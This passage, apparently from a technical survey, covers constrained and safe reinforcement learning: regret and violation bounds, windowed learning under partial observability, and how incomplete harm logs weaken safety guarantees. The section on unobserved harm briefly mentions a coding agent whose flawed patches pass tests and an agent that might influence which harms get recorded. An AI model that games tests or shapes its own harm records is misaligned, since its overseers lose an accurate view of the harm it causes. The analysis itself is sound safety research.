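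Faster rates are possible if the last policy does not need to be good. Zuo and colleagues list two algorithms from 2025 with cancellation-free regret and violation of order √T, and a third with near-constant cancellation-free violation and signed regret of order √T. None of the three guarantees that the policies converge. FlexDOME does, and with fixed settings its policy eventually has exactly zero excess and a reward within order ε of the best. This takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) episodes, or several hundred million for ε = 0.01.

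### Setting the price from current estimates

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) sets the penalty multiplier from the agent's estimated harm instead of from past violations. It does this for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees the situation before it acts but its actions do not affect later situations. In each round, the algorithm finds the lowest multiplier at which the agent's estimated harm is within the limit. If the estimated harm jumps across the limit at that multiplier, the agent mixes the policies on either side of the jump so that its estimated harm equals the limit.

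In the running example, the algorithm would find the price of 3 and mix Always Risky with Always Safe in the right proportion within a single round. Only errors in the estimates can then cause an excess. If the agent estimated Risky's harm at 0.16 instead of 0.2, for instance, it would play Risky in about 31% of rounds and exceed the limit by 0.0125. (This leaves aside the small amount of random exploration that the algorithm adds.)

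The proof ends with the same step as the one above, with the cancellation-free violation V⁺ in place of V. Pandit and colleagues show that R + ΛV⁺ is at most an estimation error, and duality gives R ≥ −λ*V⁺. Together, these inequalities bound V⁺. For a finite class of possible reward and harm functions, both regret and violation are of order √T. Only the regret bound depends on ζ, through a factor of 1/ζ, which is 20 in the example. The agent must know ζ, and the class it learns from must contain the true reward and harm functions.

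The algorithm had 6 to 9 times less violation than primal-dual and similar baselines when choosing controllers for a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building, with lower or comparable regret. Its search takes little computation because it involves one number and no planning. In a CMDP, finding the best mixture for the current estimates requires solving a constrained planning problem in every episode, which primal-dual methods were designed to avoid.

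### Learning which actions to exclude

A step-wise limit leads to a different kind of algorithm, because no mixture can make an action acceptable if its own expected harm exceeds the limit. Zuo and colleagues call an action safe if its expected harm is within the limit and every state it can lead to offers a safe action. Their algorithm starts with all actions as candidates and drops an action once the lower confidence bound on its harm exceeds the limit, or once the action has led to a state with no candidates left. It plans optimistically for reward among the remaining candidates, without a multiplier.

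The agent doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, but one must exist from the initial state. Over K episodes, the violation and the regret are both of order √K. If every action over the limit exceeds it by at least some fixed gap, the violation grows only with powers of log K. In the running example, the gap is 0.15. With 10,000 rounds and a 5% chance of error, the algorithm's confidence bound excludes Risky after about 1,450 tries. The step-wise violation stops growing at about 218, because the agent plays only Safe from then on.

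An agent takes much longer to exclude an action if the danger lies in a rare consequence. Suppose an action is harmless in itself but leads, once in a thousand times, to a state with no safe action. The agent then needs about a thousand times as many tries to exclude that action as it would need to recognise the danger from within that state. Zuo and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that no algorithm can avoid this kind of delay in general.

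The table compares the algorithms, omitting logarithms and all factors except the number of episodes or rounds, T. "Exists" means that a strictly safe policy must exist, but the agent need not know it.

| Algorithm | Violation | Regret | Strictly safe policy | Main cost in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard primal-dual | √T, signed | √T, signed | Exists | None beyond learning |
| The same with a tighter limit | 0, signed | √T, signed | Exists | A margin of order 1/√T |
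| Augmented Lagrangian | √T, cancellation-free | √T, cancellation-free | Known | Long initial phase of safe play |
| Regularised primal-dual | T^0.93, cancellation-free | T^0.93, cancellation-free | Exists | Slow convergence |
| FlexDOME | Nearly constant, cancellation-free | T^(5/6), cancellation-free | Exists | A margin of order t^(−1/6) |
| Constrained SquareCB (no state transitions) | √T, cancellation-free | √T, cancellation-free | Exists, with known margin | A factor of 1/ζ in the regret |
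| Step-wise exclusion | √T or better, step-wise | √T, signed | Not needed; a policy within the limit must exist | No actions over the limit, even rarely |

### Runs without resets

All of the CMDP algorithms so far restart in each episode, so a mistake affects at most one episode. Many agents instead run continuously. Such an agent must follow a policy for a while before it experiences the policy's long-run averages, and if it changes policies often, it may never experience those of any policy. Mixed policies also lose their value, because a single random draw of a policy at the start would fix the harm rate for the whole run.

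Theorists therefore make assumptions about how the states connect. The strongest common one is ergodicity, under which the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows, so the effects of early mistakes fade. In a weakly communicating CMDP, the agent only needs to be able to get from any state to any other under some policy, apart from some states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy.

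Under the weaker assumption there may be no best stationary policy. Suppose the agent earns 1 per round with a harm rate of 0.2 in one room, earns 0.4 with no harm in another, and spends a round without reward whenever it changes rooms. It can get arbitrarily close to an average reward of 0.55 by changing rooms more and more rarely while still spending a quarter of its time in the first room. But a stationary policy that changes rooms does so at some fixed rate and loses reward each time. The usual theorems exclude such cases by requiring that an optimal stationary policy exists.

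Yu and colleagues give the first computationally efficient algorithm with regret and signed violation of order √T for weakly communicating CMDPs with finitely many states. Earlier efficient algorithms had bounds of order T^(2/3), while earlier algorithms that reached √T required solving a problem with no known efficient solution method. Multiplier methods have trouble here because every change in λ changes the reward the agent plans for, and therefore the value of every state.

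Yu and colleagues avoid this by making the running violation z part of the state. In each round, the agent's reward is

r(s, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the violation after the action. The function Φ is zero for negative z, then rises as a quadratic up to z = √T, and then continues as a straight line of slope 2/ζ. The slope of Φ at z is the current price of harm, so the price rises with the accumulated violation but the reward function itself never changes. Over the whole run the Φ terms telescope, and the total is the agent's ordinary reward minus Φ at the final violation. In the running example with T = 10,000, the maximum slope is 40, and the price reaches 3 when the total excess is 7.5.

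In a simulation of 32,000 steps, regret and violation both grew sublinearly, while one competing algorithm had negative regret but linearly growing violation. The guarantee requires the agent to know the reward and harm of every action in every state; only the transitions may be unknown. The agent must also know ζ and bounds on how much the starting state can affect long-run reward and harm. The computation grows as S²A·T^(5/2), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations for 10 states, 2 actions and a million rounds.

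### Primal-dual training from human feedback

When people supply the harm signal, the agent has to infer expected harm from their judgments before it can adjust the multiplier. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) analyses this case for discounted CMDPs. Safe RLHF fits separate models of helpfulness and harm to human judgments and then trains the policy against them. Liu and colleagues instead use the judgments directly in each update, without fitting these models.

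Human evaluators compare pairs of trajectories, such as conversations, and say which is more helpful and which is more harmless. They also judge whether single trajectories are harmless. The algorithm uses a known formula to convert the share of evaluators who prefer one trajectory into an estimated difference in value. The policy step uses the comparisons, and the multiplier step uses the judgments of single trajectories.

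After T updates, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation are both at most of order

1/√T + L√(log M/M) + γ^H/(1 − γ),

where M is the number of evaluators per question, H is the length of the trajectories, and L measures how strongly an error in the observed share distorts the estimated value. The first term is the usual primal-dual rate. The second comes from having finitely many evaluators, and more updates don't reduce it. The third comes from cutting trajectories short and soon becomes negligible as H grows.

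The constant L can be very large. If nearly every evaluator prefers the same trajectory, a tiny change in the share who prefer it corresponds to a big change in value. For the logistic formula in Liu and colleagues' simulation, with value differences of up to 10, L is about 22,000. With 256 evaluators per question, the second term is far larger than any possible violation, so the bound is uninformative. The simulation, in a CMDP with 10 states and 4 actions, did much better than the bound, and the violation fell at nearly the same rate with 16, 64 or 256 simulated evaluators.

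That experiment did not involve a language model, and the algorithm would be impractical for one as it stands because it queries every state and action in each update. A second version can make far fewer queries per update, but its first error term shrinks only as T^(−1/4) and is multiplied by the number of state-action pairs. In both versions, the violation bound allows cancellation between training policies.

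## Hidden state with observed harm

The algorithms for constrained MDPs choose each action according to the current state, so an agent that can't see the state can't run them without changes. Its problem can be described as a constrained POMDP (CPOMDP), in which the agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected harm within the limit, using only observations of the state. The learning algorithm still receives a correct harm signal in every round.

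### Beliefs and histories

An agent that knows the transition probabilities P and the observation probabilities O can keep a belief b, where b(s) is the probability of state s given everything the agent has seen and done. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a)·b(s),

where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the corner example, Risky causes a collision with probability 0.4 when somebody is there. Suppose the situation round the corner changes with probability 0.1 per round, and a sensor reports it correctly 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, a report of "somebody" raises the agent's belief that somebody is there to 0.8. If the next report is "clear", the belief falls to 0.42, so Risky has an expected harm of 0.17. An agent that remembered only the latest report would have a belief of 0.2 and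 an expected harm of 0.08.

The belief retains everything in the history that matters for later decisions. As *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) explains, this turns a POMDP into a fully observable MDP whose states are beliefs. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and a learning agent that doesn't know P and O can't compute them. It has only the history, which grows every round. With 5 observations and 4 actions, there are about 51 trillion possible histories after ten actions.

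Harm can also depend directly on earlier events. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a safety model on stretches of behaviour, each labelled safe or unsafe. In their experiments, a policy given only the current state could not fully satisfy a constraint that depended on earlier events.

In the worst case, these problems are intractable. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning in a known POMDP is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026), this holds even if the observations contain no randomness. Writing down the best policy can also take exponential space (*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, 2022).

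Long-run averages are harder still, because no algorithm can compute or even approximate the best long-run average reward of every POMDP. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) recalls this result and shows that this reward can be approximated in exponential time if the agent has, in every round, some chance of seeing the true state.

Learning can require exponentially many trials even with unlimited computing power. For example, if a lock has a 20-digit code with four choices per digit and gives no sign of progress until the last digit, an agent may need about 4²⁰, or a trillion, attempts to open it.

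### Planning with a known model

Most earlier theory on CPOMDPs assumes that the planner knows the model. Zaccaria and colleagues list several such methods, including one from 2019 that runs in polynomial time for any fixed horizon, approximately satisfies the limit and approximately maximises reward. A 2018 tree-search method needs only a simulator, but its guarantee is asymptotic.

Even with a perfect planner, a limit on expected harm can have the same odd effect as in the lottery example. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover choosing between two tunnels. The more rewarding one is rocky with probability 0.5, rocks cause damage of 10, and the limit on expected damage is 5. The rover's expected damage in that tunnel is 8 after a warning from its sensor and 2 after an all-clear. The average is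 exactly 5, which the limit allows, so the best policy sends the rover into the tunnel despite the warning.

Ho and colleagues therefore require the expected total damage, past and future, to stay within the limit after every possible history. Under this rule, the rover has to take the other tunnel after a warning.

A single multiplier for all histories causes a related problem. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) tested a planner on a puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent can listen before opening either. With one multiplier, the planner settled on a low penalty for harm and opened a door immediately, often violating the limit. It listened first when later histories had separate multipliers.

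Partial knowledge of the model can also help during learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) uses it to build a "shield" that allows the agent only safe actions.

### Replacing the history with a window

If the last few rounds reveal nearly everything about the current state, the agent can ignore earlier rounds. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) used this idea to learn near-optimal policies but set no limit on harm. Zaccaria and colleagues added one in October 2026. They treat the last l + 1 observations and l actions as the state of an ordinary constrained MDP.

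The belief for each window starts from the initial distribution of states and is updated using only the rounds in that window. The window model averages reward, harm and the probabilities of the next observation over this belief. In the real world, these quantities depend on the full history, so the model is only approximate.

The approximation is good if old information fades. Zaccaria and colleagues assume *filter stability*: there is a constant κ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two histories h and h′, any action a and any observation o,

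‖b(h, a, o) − b(h′, a, o)‖ ≤ (1 − κ)·‖b(h) − b(h′)‖.

Here b(h) is the belief after history h, and the distance between two beliefs is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Each shared round therefore reduces the distance by at least a fraction κ. After l shared rounds, the distance between the belief computed from the window and the full-history belief is at most (1 − κ)^l.

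The method uses discounted totals, in which round t has weight γᵗ. Let Δ be the largest possible gap between the window model's prediction of total harm and the true value. The error in the current round's expected harm is at most 2(1 − κ)^l, and the errors in the next observation's probabilities add up to at most the same amount. Those errors can affect a future total of up to 1/(1 − γ). The gap from the next round onwards is again at most Δ, so

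Δ ≤ 2(1 − κ)^l + 2γ(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ) + γΔ.

Solving for Δ gives the error bound

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l/(1 − γ)².

The same bound applies to reward. Zaccaria and colleagues also prove, conversely, that every policy using the full history has a counterpart that uses only windows and whose predicted reward and harm are within δ(l) of the original's true values. They can therefore compare the learner with the best policy of any kind that respects the limit.

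### The tightened limit and the two bounds

A policy that meets the limit d on total discounted harm in the window model may exceed it in reality by up to δ(l). The designers can therefore give the algorithm a lower limit, d′ = d − δ(l). Every policy that meets d′ in the model then meets d in reality.

This requires some slack. If some policy keeps true harm below d by a margin ζ, the margin left in the window model is

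ζ′ = ζ − (d − d′) − δ(l),

which must be positive. With d′ = d − δ(l), ζ must therefore be larger than 2δ(l).

The algorithm is the primal-dual method with partial policy steps, applied to windows. Let A be the number of actions and e the error in its estimates of reward and harm. After K updates, the average reward shortfall is at most

2δ(l) + [d − d′ + δ(l)]₊/((1 − γ)ζ′) + 2(1 + ζ′)e/((1 − γ)ζ′) + C_r/√K,

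and the average violation is at most

[d′ − d + δ(l)]₊ + 2(1 + ζ′)e + C_h/√K.

The constants are

C_r = (2 + (1 − γ)ζ′)·√(2 log A)/((1 − γ)³ζ′) + (1 + (1 − γ)d′)/((1 − γ)²ζ′)

C_h = (2 + (1 − γ)ζ′)·√(2 log A)/(1 − γ)² + 2(1 + (1 − γ)d′)/(1 − γ).

In the reward bound, 2δ(l) accounts for the window model's errors in predicting reward. The next term accounts for the good policies that a tighter limit rules out. Tightening the limit by one unit lowers the reward by at most 1/((1 − γ)ζ′). The terms with e come from estimation. Only the last term, the usual primal-dual error, shrinks as the number of updates K grows.

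The bracketed term in the violation bound is the harm that the window model may have missed. Tightening the limit by δ(l) reduces this term to zero.

### What the window costs

With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, δ(l) equals 200/2^l, so the shortest window that brings it below 0.1 is l = 11. With 5 observations and 4 actions, there are 5¹² × 4¹¹, or about 10¹⁵, possible windows of this length. The algorithm updates its policy for each of them in every iteration. At eight bytes per action probability, the policy table alone would take up about 33 petabytes.

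A limit of α = 0.05 per round corresponds to d = 0.5. If a harmless policy exists, ζ is also 0.5, and l = 11 leaves ζ′ = 0.305. The last term of the violation bound is then about 359/√K, so reducing it to 0.1, or 0.01 per round, takes about 13 million updates.

The reward bound is much weaker. Tightening reduces the guaranteed reward by 6.4, when the largest possible total reward is 10. This is pessimistic, because the bound allows for a loss of 33 units of reward per unit of harm avoided. If the loss were 3 units, as in the running example, the same tightening would reduce reward by about 0.6. If the loss per unit isn't known to be smaller than 33, getting the two window terms in the reward bound below 1 requires l = 14, which multiplies the number of windows by 8,000.

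The agent also has to estimate the values of its policies from experience. For a fixed window, Zaccaria and colleagues derive a sample requirement of order 1/x⁴, up to logarithmic factors, where x is the target accuracy minus the error that the window and the estimator can't remove. The result assumes the learning policies keep visiting all the relevant windows, which the algorithm doesn't ensure by itself.

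Zaccaria and colleagues describe their result as the first finite-time learning guarantee to bound both reward and harm in a CPOMDP. Other recent work on windows does not bound harm. For example, *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) proves a regret bound with a term of order T^(3/4) plus a window error that grows in proportion to T.

*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) reduces the data needed for a fixed window from order 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε², where ε is the accuracy. That amount still grows exponentially with the window. In the paper's demonstration, with three actions and a smallest observation probability of 0.025, each round added to the window multiplies it by at least 14,400.

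### The gridworld experiment

Zaccaria and colleagues tested their method on a 7×7 grid. The agent starts at the left edge and earns reward once it reaches a goal on the opposite side. Each step in an unsafe cell counts as harm. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise in a random one. It sees one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", instead of its position, and 10% of the time the label is random. The discount factor is 0.9 and the limit on total discounted harm is 0.692.

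The table gives averages over all 10,000 policies from each training run, with reference policies from planners that knew the model.

| Policy | Full-length windows | Reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, l = 0 | 5 | 1.599 | 1.374 |
| Learned, l = 1 | 100 | 1.885 | 1.233 |
| Learned, l = 2 | 2,000 | 2.750 | 1.023 |
| Learned, l = 3 | 40,000 | 3.175 | 0.991 |
| Learned, l = 4 | 800,000 | 3.329 | 0.929 |
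| Planner, hidden state | – | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Planner, hidden state, no limit | – | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Planner, visible state | – | 4.162 | 0.692 |

Longer windows raised reward and reduced harm, but even with l = 4 the average harm was 34% above the limit. The learner's reward of 3.329 therefore looks closer to the planner's 3.426 than it is. Zaccaria and colleagues didn't know κ for the grid, so they did not tighten the limit in these runs. When they tightened it for l = 3, both harm and reward fell.

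When the state is hidden, the planner gets about 18% less reward and causes nearly the same harm. Because the planner's agent is unsure of its position, it tends to leave some unsafe cells by moving towards the edge of the grid instead of through the central corridor.

These runs used exact values for each policy in the window model, which a real learner wouldn't have. Estimating those values from sampled trajectories generally made both reward and harm worse. The runs also used larger policy steps than the theorem prescribes. With the prescribed steps, hundreds to thousands of times smaller for K = 1,000, violations fell further but reward improved much more slowly.

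### When the past doesn't fade

Filter stability is a demanding assumption. In the corner example, it holds with κ = 0.56 if the situation changes with probability 0.3 per round, but it fails with the original probability of 0.1. With 0.1, the agent's belief that somebody is there is 0.081 after two reports of "clear" and 0.047 after three. A report of "somebody" then raises these beliefs to 0.441 and 0.389, so the same report widens the gap between them from 0.034 to 0.051.

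Zaccaria and colleagues suggest checking the assumption with a test from McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*. For any two states, the test measures how much their next-state distributions overlap and how much their observation distributions overlap. If the smallest overlaps are u and v, the condition is

(1 − u)(2 − v) < 1.

The left side is 0.64 for the fast-changing corner and 1.28 for the slow one. Passing the test guarantees only that disagreements shrink on average over observations, but the window theorem requires them to shrink after every observation. The test also can't certify the gridworld, because two distant cells have no next cell in common, so u is 0.

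Jordan and Kamgarpour use a simpler condition, that every transition has probability at least p and every observation at least q. From this they derive κ = Spq, where S is the number of states. This gives κ = 0.04 for the slow corner, but the gap there widened, so their condition can't guarantee that the gap shrinks after every observation.

Some forgetting still occurs in the slow corner. An older result that McDonald and Yüksel quote implies that the gap may first grow by a factor of about 16, but in the long run shrinks by 20% per round. Zaccaria and colleagues note that their results extend to shrinkage over several rounds, so the method can still work here with a longer window.

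No window is long enough if an old event has permanent effects that later observations don't reveal. Suppose an agent can knock a safety guard off a machine, which then does harm with probability 0.2 in every round, and no later observation shows that the guard is missing. Once the knock is no longer in the window, the belief computed from the window starts from the initial distribution, in which the guard is in place. With l = 4 and γ = 0.9, the model predicts a total harm of 0.62 for knocking the guard off in the first round, but the true total is 1.8. This policy would meet the gridworld's limit of 0.692 in the model and exceed it by more than 1 in reality. Anjarlekar and colleagues explain filter stability as a condition that keeps the system from getting trapped in a subset of states. In this example, the system is trapped in the states where the guard is missing.

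The agent's harm log would still record the extra harm. A caution controller needs only this log, so it could respond without information about the guard. But its guarantee would fail too if the fallback action couldn't stop the harm.

### What the guarantee covers

The violation bound is signed and averages over the training policies. Zaccaria and colleagues say that it ensures neither safety in every iteration nor good performance from the final policy. Their limit, like the rover's, applies to an expectation from the start of the run, so a policy may take large risks after an unlucky observation. Because they discount harm, their theorem doesn't bound its long-run average.

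The learner records the true harm of every action during training and uses these records to estimate how much harm each policy does. If harms were missing from the records, the estimates would be too low and so would the multiplier.

The finished policy, however, chooses actions using only the window, which contains observations and actions but no harm signals. Designers could therefore train it where they can measure every harm and deploy it where they can't, provided the two environments behave alike. But the policy also ignores useful evidence. Even after a collision, which proves that somebody was round the corner, the agent may play Risky again in the next round unless the designers include the harm signal among the observations.

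## Unobserved harm and what it does to the guarantee

All the guarantees so far require the harm signal to reach the learning algorithm during training. That signal is missing for the coding agent whose flawed patches pass the tests, and no algorithm can recover it from the remaining records.

### Two worlds with the same log

The running example can take place in either of two worlds.

| World | Risky's true harm rate | Share of harms recorded | Risky's recorded harm rate | Best permitted reward |
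|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.04 | All | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Severe | 0.20 | One in five | 0.04 | 0.55 |

In both worlds, Risky earns 1 and, with probability 0.04, puts a harm in the log, while Safe earns 0.4 and never does. The agent has no data before its first action, so that action has the same probabilities in both worlds. The same is then true of the first log entry, the second action, and so on to the end of the run. The expected share of rounds in which the agent plays Risky, x, is therefore the same in the mild world as in the severe one, whatever the algorithm.

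To respect the limit of 0.05 in the severe world, the agent needs x ≤ 0.25. It then earns at most 0.55 in the mild world, where it could have earned 1.00 without breaking the limit. If it earns the full 1.00 in the mild world, its harm rate in the severe world is 0.20. An agent that exceeds the limit by e in the severe world falls short of 1.00 by 0.45 − 3e in the mild one. This trade-off does not depend on the number of rounds T.

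The argument has four premises:

1. As far as the designers know, both worlds are possible.
2. Every policy produces the same distribution of signals in both worlds. (Signals include rewards and observations as well as the harm log.)
3. The agent's choices depend only on its past signals, its past actions and random numbers.
4. Behaviour that earns the best permitted reward in the mild world breaks the limit in the severe one.

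Like any algorithm, the agent can base its choices only on what reaches it. The designers can make the signals differ between the two worlds by paying for audits that uncover some of the missing harms. They can also rule out the severe world if they have independent evidence that the log records more than one harm in five. The conflict between the two worlds matters little if the fallback action, Safe, is nearly as good as the risky one. If Safe earned 0.95, always playing it would lose only 0.05 in the mild world.

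Designers may also settle for a weaker guarantee that limits only the harm they expect. Suppose they consider the mild world 90% likely. Risky then has an expected harm of 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.056, so the agent may play it in 89% of rounds. But if the world is severe, the harm rate is 0.18.

### When only a fraction of harms is recorded

Suppose each harm enters the log with probability q, independently of everything else. Risky then has a recorded harm rate of 0.2q. The caution controller raises λ after each recorded harm, so in the long run it holds the recorded rate at α, provided that Risky's recorded rate is above α. The true rate is then

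true harm rate = α/q.

With q = 0.5, this is 0.10, twice the limit. If q is 0.25 or less, the limit on recorded harm no longer binds. With q = 0.2, an agent that always plays Risky has a recorded harm rate of only 0.04. The controller lowers λ by 0.001 per round on average, and the agent keeps playing Risky, with a true harm rate of 0.20.

| Share recorded (q) | Rounds with Risky | Recorded harm | True harm | Reward |
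|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 31% | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The agent's reward rises as the records get worse, while its recorded harm stays the same or falls. Someone who saw only the log and the rewards would think the agent had improved. With q = 0.2, about 2,000 harms occur over 10,000 rounds, but the log contains only about 400, which is 100 below the limit.

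Methods for constrained MDPs have the same problem. If a policy's true harm rate is h(π), its recorded rate is q·h(π), so the constraint q·h(π) ≤ α only requires that h(π) ≤ α/q. The algorithm solves the constrained problem correctly, but with the wrong limit on true harm. This assumes that q doesn't depend on what the agent does, which is false if the agent can influence which harms are recorded.

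### Why more data does not help

More data makes the agent more certain of the wrong number. With q = 0.5, a million rounds of Risky give an estimated harm rate of about 0.1000 with a standard error of 0.0003, while the true rate is 0.2. The controller's own bound shows the same thing. Its recorded excess is at most 11/T, so expected harm per round is at most

0.05/q + 11/(qT).

For q = 0.5 this is 0.1022 after 10,000 rounds and 0.100022 after a million. The bound converges quickly, but to 0.10.

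Random errors that average zero do much less damage, because under Overman and Bayati's bound their effect on the average fades over time. But when half the harms are unobserved, the errors all have the same sign, and the excess is 0.05 after 10,000 rounds and still 0.05 after a million.

If the designers know q exactly, they can correct for the missing records on average by counting each recorded harm as 1/q harms. With q = 0.5, a true harm counts as 2 half the time and as 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. The guarantee therefore fails because q is unknown, not simply because some records are missing.

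An agent that estimates the future harm of each action and picks the action with the lowest estimate can underestimate harm, even if the errors in its estimates average zero. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes this bias. Suppose two actions both have an expected harm of 0.2, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 0.05 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 0.15 in three cases out of four and 0.25 in the fourth, so it averages 0.175. Gao and colleagues compared the estimates of two standard constrained methods with the actual harm over 1,000 episodes. In several simulated environments, both methods consistently underestimated the harm during training.

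This bias arises even when the agent sees every harm, and it shrinks as the estimates become more accurate. As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose storing the unsafe states the agent has visited and adding an extra cost to states that resemble them. This reduced violations in their experiments, but it can't help with unrecorded harm, because the agent stores a state only if it has observed a cost there.

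### Partial monitoring

Game theorists have worked out exactly which targets an agent can reach when it does not see its payoffs. In a game with partial monitoring, as in Blackwell's setting, the agent chooses an action i and the environment chooses an action j. The pair determines a payoff vector, which the agent does not see, and a probability distribution over signals. The agent sees one signal drawn from that distribution. It knows the rules of the game, including which signals each pair can produce.

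If the environment uses the mixed action y, each of the agent's actions has its own distribution of signals. The list of these distributions, one per action, is the *flag* of y. The agent can learn the flag by trying every action often enough, but it can never distinguish two mixed actions that have the same flag. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2013), in *A Primal Condition for Approachability with Partial Monitoring*, write the payoffs compatible with a flag h, when the agent uses the mix x, as

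m(x, h) = {r(x, y) : y has flag h},

where r(x, y) is the expected payoff vector.

In the running example, suppose the log records each harm with at least a known probability q₀. Let y now be the probability that Risky does harm, and a the probability that it leads to a recorded harm. Safe never leaves a record, so the flag depends only on a, and y can be anything from a to min(1, a/q₀). If the agent plays Risky with probability x, the compatible payoffs have a reward of 0.4 + 0.6x and a harm rate between xa and x·min(1, a/q₀).

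With a = 0.04 and q₀ = 0.2, the harm rate of Always Risky can be anywhere from 0.04 (the mild world) to 0.20 (the severe world). At x = 0.25, the range is 0.01 to 0.05, so the limit holds in every world that could have produced the log.

### The exact condition

Perchet (2011), in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring*, proved that this kind of check is both necessary and sufficient. A closed convex target set C is approachable if and only if

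for every flag h there is a mix x with m(x, h) ⊆ C.

In Blackwell's response form, the agent needs a good reply to every mixed action of the environment. Here, for each flag, it needs a single reply that works against all the mixed actions sharing that flag. If the agent can see the environment's actions, each flag belongs to a single mixed action and the two conditions are the same.

The necessity proof generalizes the two-worlds argument. Suppose that for some flag, every mix x has a compatible payoff outside C. If the environment uses only mixed actions with that flag, the agent's expected behaviour does not depend on which ones it uses. Let x̄ be the agent's average mix over the run. The environment can then use a single mixed action with that flag throughout the run that puts the payoff of x̄ outside C. Perchet shows that the expected distance from C stays above a fixed positive number,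 however long the run.

To prove sufficiency, we have the agent choose a mix from a finite list in each round. Its algorithm makes every frequently used mix nearly the best reply to the average flag over the rounds in which that mix was used. If we group these rounds by mix, all payoffs compatible with a group's average flag are close to C. The overall average payoff is a weighted average of the group averages, so the convexity of C keeps it close to C too.

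### Robust approachability

In their 2011 paper, Mannor and colleagues put the same idea in a form called *robust approachability*. In each round the agent receives a set of possible payoff vectors instead of a single one. The average of several sets contains every average that one can form by picking one vector from each. The agent succeeds if the farthest point of the average set approaches the target:

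sup over d in the average set of (distance from d to C) → 0.

Suppose the log contains 20 harms after 1,000 rounds. If each harm had at least a 0.5 probability of being logged, the true average is between 0.02 and about 0.04 harms per round, ignoring random variation, which is within the limit of 0.05. If the probability may be as low as 0.2, the range extends to 0.10, and the agent has to become more cautious even though its true average may well be 0.02.

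A limit on harm alone defines a half-space. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2013 that if an agent can force its average into a half-space at all, it can do so with one fixed mix of actions, without using any signals. When a harmless fallback action exists, always taking it is such a mix, so the agent can meet the limit itself even if harm is hidden.

Several requirements can become impossible to meet together. In an example that Mannor and colleagues adapt from Perchet, the agent chooses a number p between 0 and 1, the environment chooses l, and the payoff is (p − l, l − p). Both coordinates should average at most zero. An agent that sees l can achieve this by copying it from round to round. Without any signal it can't, and an environment that knows the agent's average p can set l to 0 or 1, whichever is farther from that average, so that one coordinate averages at least 1/2.

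In the running example, hidden harm doesn't lower the reward the agent can guarantee, but it can stop the agent from earning more. Whether the world is mild or severe, the agent can guarantee a reward of 0.55 within the limit by playing Risky 25% of the time, even without a complete log. If the world is mild, a complete log would also let the agent discover this and earn 1.00.

The example avoids the difficulty with two coordinates because the reward is certain once x is fixed, so the highest compatible harm can occur together with the lowest compatible reward. Mannor and colleagues call this the upper-right-corner property. They prove that when it holds, an agent that can't see its payoffs can reach any fixed target that sets an upper limit on each coordinate, provided it could reach that target with full information. To do so, it can run Blackwell's algorithm, treating the worst compatible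 payoffs as the real ones.

### Using a lower bound on the recording rate

For a log that catches each harm with probability at least q₀, the worst compatible harm is the recorded harm divided by q₀. It stays within the limit if

recorded harm rate ≤ αq₀.

Designers can therefore run the ordinary caution controller with αq₀ as its limit. In the example, the expected number of recorded harms is at most αq₀T + 11. At least a fraction q₀ of all harms is recorded on average, so the expected true harm rate is at most α + 11/(q₀T). With q₀ = 0.5, the excess over α is at most 22/T, or 0.0022 after 10,000 rounds.

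The agent loses reward if q₀ is lower than q. With q₀ = 0.5, the recorded limit is 0.025. If the log records half of the harms, the agent plays Risky in 25% of rounds and earns the full 0.55. If the log records all of them, the agent plays Risky in only 12.5% of rounds and earns 0.475, with a harm rate of half the limit α. In general, the long-run harm rate is αq₀/q while the recorded limit binds, so it exceeds α if q₀ is higher than q. If the designers assume 0.5 and the true value is 0.25, the harm rate is again 0.10.

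If the designers can't rule out q = 0, the log is useless as evidence of safety, because a recorded rate of zero is compatible with Risky doing harm every time. Only the fallback action is certain to be harmless. The agent can still play Risky in a fixed 5% of rounds and earn 0.43, as it would against the worst environment in Blackwell's setting.

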